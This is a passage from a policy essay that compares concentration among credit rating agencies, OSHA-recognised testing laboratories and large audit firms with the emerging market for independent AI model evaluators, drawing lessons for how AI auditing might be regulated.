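Most bond issuers buy at least two ratings, but this did not create much competition either, because for a long time the obvious two were Moody's and S&P. Sean Egan, whose company Egan-Jones competes with them, told the Senate committee that they were a "partner monopoly", because hiring one usually meant hiring the other. A law that required every AI developer to hire two evaluators could have the same effect if two organisations were much better known than the rest.

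Rules that protect independence can also favour large rating agencies. The SEC bars an agency from issuing a rating at the request of a client that provided 10 percent or more of its revenue in the previous financial year. S&P earned $3.3 billion from ratings in 2023, so a client would have to pay it $330 million to reach the limit. An agency with revenue of $20 million would reach it with a $2 million client. In March 2026 the SEC refused Egan-Jones a one-time exemption from the limit, and the company complained that the decision stifled competition (Egan-Jones, 2026). In August the SEC also refused to recognise its ratings of government and asset-backed securities, this time because its application contained inaccurate information (Corso, *SEC Rejects Egan-Jones' Bid To Rate Gov't Securities, ABS*, 2026).

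### Two laboratories and open recognition

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates American workplaces, requires employers to use certain equipment only if an outside laboratory has certified it. Its rules originally named Underwriters Laboratories (UL) and Factory Mutual as acceptable certifiers. A manufacturer of electrical switches, for example, had little reason to pay a third laboratory for a certificate, even if that laboratory was equally good at testing them.

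OSHA had a procedure for accrediting other laboratories as early as 1973, but never put it into effect. In March 1984 it proposed removing the two names and accepting tests from any properly accredited laboratory. The final rule, recorded in OSHA's *Safety Testing* (1988), replaced the names in 23 provisions with "nationally recognized testing laboratory". The term is nearly the same as the SEC's, but OSHA published a definition and a procedure for meeting it.

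According to OSHA (1995), UL and Factory Mutual kept their status through temporary recognition when the new rule took effect. UL's recognition lasted five years, until June 1993, after which it had to apply for renewal. This gave manufacturers time to adjust without permanently exempting UL from the test that newcomers had to pass. By contrast, the SEC's original three agencies did not have to apply until Congress intervened 30 years later.

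OSHA also recognises a laboratory only for the specific test standards it has asked for and can carry out properly. A newcomer can therefore start with one type of product and expand, while the SEC's applicants needed a national reputation before they could begin.

New laboratories did enter. OSHA recognised TÜV Rheinland of North America, part of a German testing group, in 1995, according to OSHA's *Underwriters Laboratories Incorporated*. The list OSHA published in May 2009 includes the Canadian Standards Association and Intertek. A Japanese laboratory joined in July 2025, according to PolicyRisk's *UL Gets More Room to Test Products Under OSHA Rules*. OSHA now recognises roughly 20 laboratories.

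The list of recognised laboratories does not show how much work each one gets. UL could still have most of the market, and without market-share figures nobody can say whether the reform reduced concentration as well as allowing entry. But the rule change achieved more than the SEC's in one important respect, because a certificate from any recognised laboratory satisfies OSHA. An employer needs to know only that a machine has passed, whereas bond investors compare borrowers on a scale and so have more reason to want every borrower rated by the same agency.

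UL also kept influence by writing many of the test standards that OSHA accepts. Even when a manufacturer chooses another evaluator, that evaluator often has to test products against UL's specifications. An AI regulator could likewise license 20 evaluators and leave decisions about as concentrated as before if all the evaluators ran a benchmark that one company had built.

The resources account explains some of the entry. TÜV Rheinland, Intertek and the Canadian Standards Association were established testing organisations that could pay for laboratories and for seeking recognition in another country. But their money was not enough while OSHA's rules named UL and Factory Mutual. The lock-in here came mainly from the wording of a regulation, and it ended when OSHA changed that wording.

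### Four audit firms that no regulator chose

Since the 1930s, American law has required companies that sell securities to the public to have independent accountants audit their financial statements. It sets qualifications for auditors but has never required companies to use a particular firm. Even so, Deloitte, PwC, EY and KPMG audit nearly all of the largest American companies.

Two mergers in 1989 reduced the eight leading accounting firms to six, another in 1998 left five, and Arthur Andersen's collapse in 2002 after the Enron scandal left four. If the leading firms had equal shares throughout, the Herfindahl index of market concentration would have doubled from 0.125 to 0.25 over those 13 years without any official decision about who should do the work.

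Scale is the most obvious explanation. A multinational with subsidiaries in 60 countries needs an auditor that can check the accounts in all of them, and a small firm cannot build that network for one client. Reputation also matters, because directors are unlikely to face criticism for hiring a famous auditor, even if a smaller one would have done the work as well. Both advantages grow as a firm gains clients, so an early start can help even when no regulator rewards it.

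Andersen's collapse shows that an early start does not protect a firm forever. Andersen had operated since 1913, but it lost nearly all of its clients within months. Most of them moved to the four remaining large firms, and no smaller competitor grew enough to take Andersen's place. The conditions that limited the number of large firms had not changed.

Two later reforms had little effect on concentration. After Enron, Congress barred auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit, and set up a board to supervise auditors. Any firm that audits companies listed in the United States must register with the board. Registering allowed small firms to compete, but they still lacked a network of offices. Since 2016 the European Union has required listed companies, banks and insurers to change their audit firm periodically, normally after ten years. Large companies have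 mostly switched from one of the four to another. Rotation can stop an auditor from becoming too close to a client, but it spreads the work to newcomers only if they are able to do it.

The SEC may not have caused all the concentration in credit ratings. Four firms came to dominate auditing without anything like the 1976 letter, and Moody's and S&P were far ahead before they got theirs. An official choice probably matters most when it prevents a capable competitor from being considered at all, as happened to laboratories before 1988 and to the Japanese rating agency that spent a decade trying to get recognition.

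Scale also lets firms move from one field into another. Deloitte and EY already have several people each on JTC 21, and one of the people credited on *Frontier AI Auditing* works for UL Solutions, the testing company that grew out of Underwriters Laboratories. These organisations came to AI late, but they have clients, offices and reputations that a new specialist evaluator would take decades to build.

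### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Brundage and colleagues compare AI auditing with the checks on consumer products, company accounts and food supply chains. They argue that AI developers could share secrets with auditors under strict conditions, as companies already do with financial auditors and product testing laboratories. They also note that independent scrutiny of many other technologies began only after major disasters. Similarly, the SEC had been considering how to regulate rating agencies since 1994, but Congress replaced the old system only after Enron and WorldCom collapsed.

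AI regulators may not have that much time. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep changing their models and the software around them. A bond rating also needs updating, but the bond stays the same for years. Brundage and colleagues want each audit finding to state the conditions under which it holds and to expire when those conditions change.

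AI evaluations go out of date sooner than credit ratings, which could weaken early evaluators. Moody's and S&P have about 1.7 million current ratings between them, whereas an AI evaluator's report on a model from two years ago is of little use to anyone choosing a model today. But an evaluator's security arrangements, staff and relationships with developers last longer than its results. Rules about experience could also prolong a short head start. If a regulator now applied the 2006 reform's requirement for three years of use, it would admit only evaluators that people were already relying on in December 2023. METR might qualify, but an excellent organisation founded in 2025 would have to wait until 2028.

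AI evaluators also have very few potential clients. The rating agencies told the Senate committee that no single issuer paid them as much as 1 percent of their revenue, so losing one client would not threaten their independence. If six frontier developers paid an AI evaluator equal fees, each would supply 17 percent of its income. The SEC's 10 percent limit would prohibit all six contracts. An evaluator would need at least 11 equal clients to comply, and there may not be 11 frontier developers. Public or pooled funding is therefore more important in AI than it has been for bonds.

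An AI evaluator's mistakes are also harder to detect than a credit rating agency's. Investors can compare ratings with what happened to the bonds. The Senate committee reported that well under 1 percent of debt with the top rating defaulted within ten years, compared with about 45 percent of debt rated B, so an agency that mixed them up would soon have a bad record. AI disasters are rarer, and there are far fewer models than bonds. Suppose an evaluator approves 20 models, each with a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe that a better evaluator would have foreseen. There is an 82 percent chance that no catastrophe happens and the evaluator's record looks perfect. Reputation is therefore a poor guide to an evaluator's quality, and early evaluators could keep good reputations they don't deserve.

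The biggest difference between AI and these other fields may be that developers control access. A rating agency can judge a listed company from its published accounts, and some agencies rate borrowers without meeting them. Anyone can buy a machine and test it. But AI evaluators need the developer's consent to test a model before its release.

OSHA did not need to solve this problem because employers may not use the equipment its rules cover without a certificate. Manufacturers therefore take their products to a laboratory willingly, and open recognition gives them a choice of laboratories. American states have so far adopted the requirement and the recognition separately. California offers evaluators recognition that developers can ignore, while Illinois requires an audit but does not license auditors.
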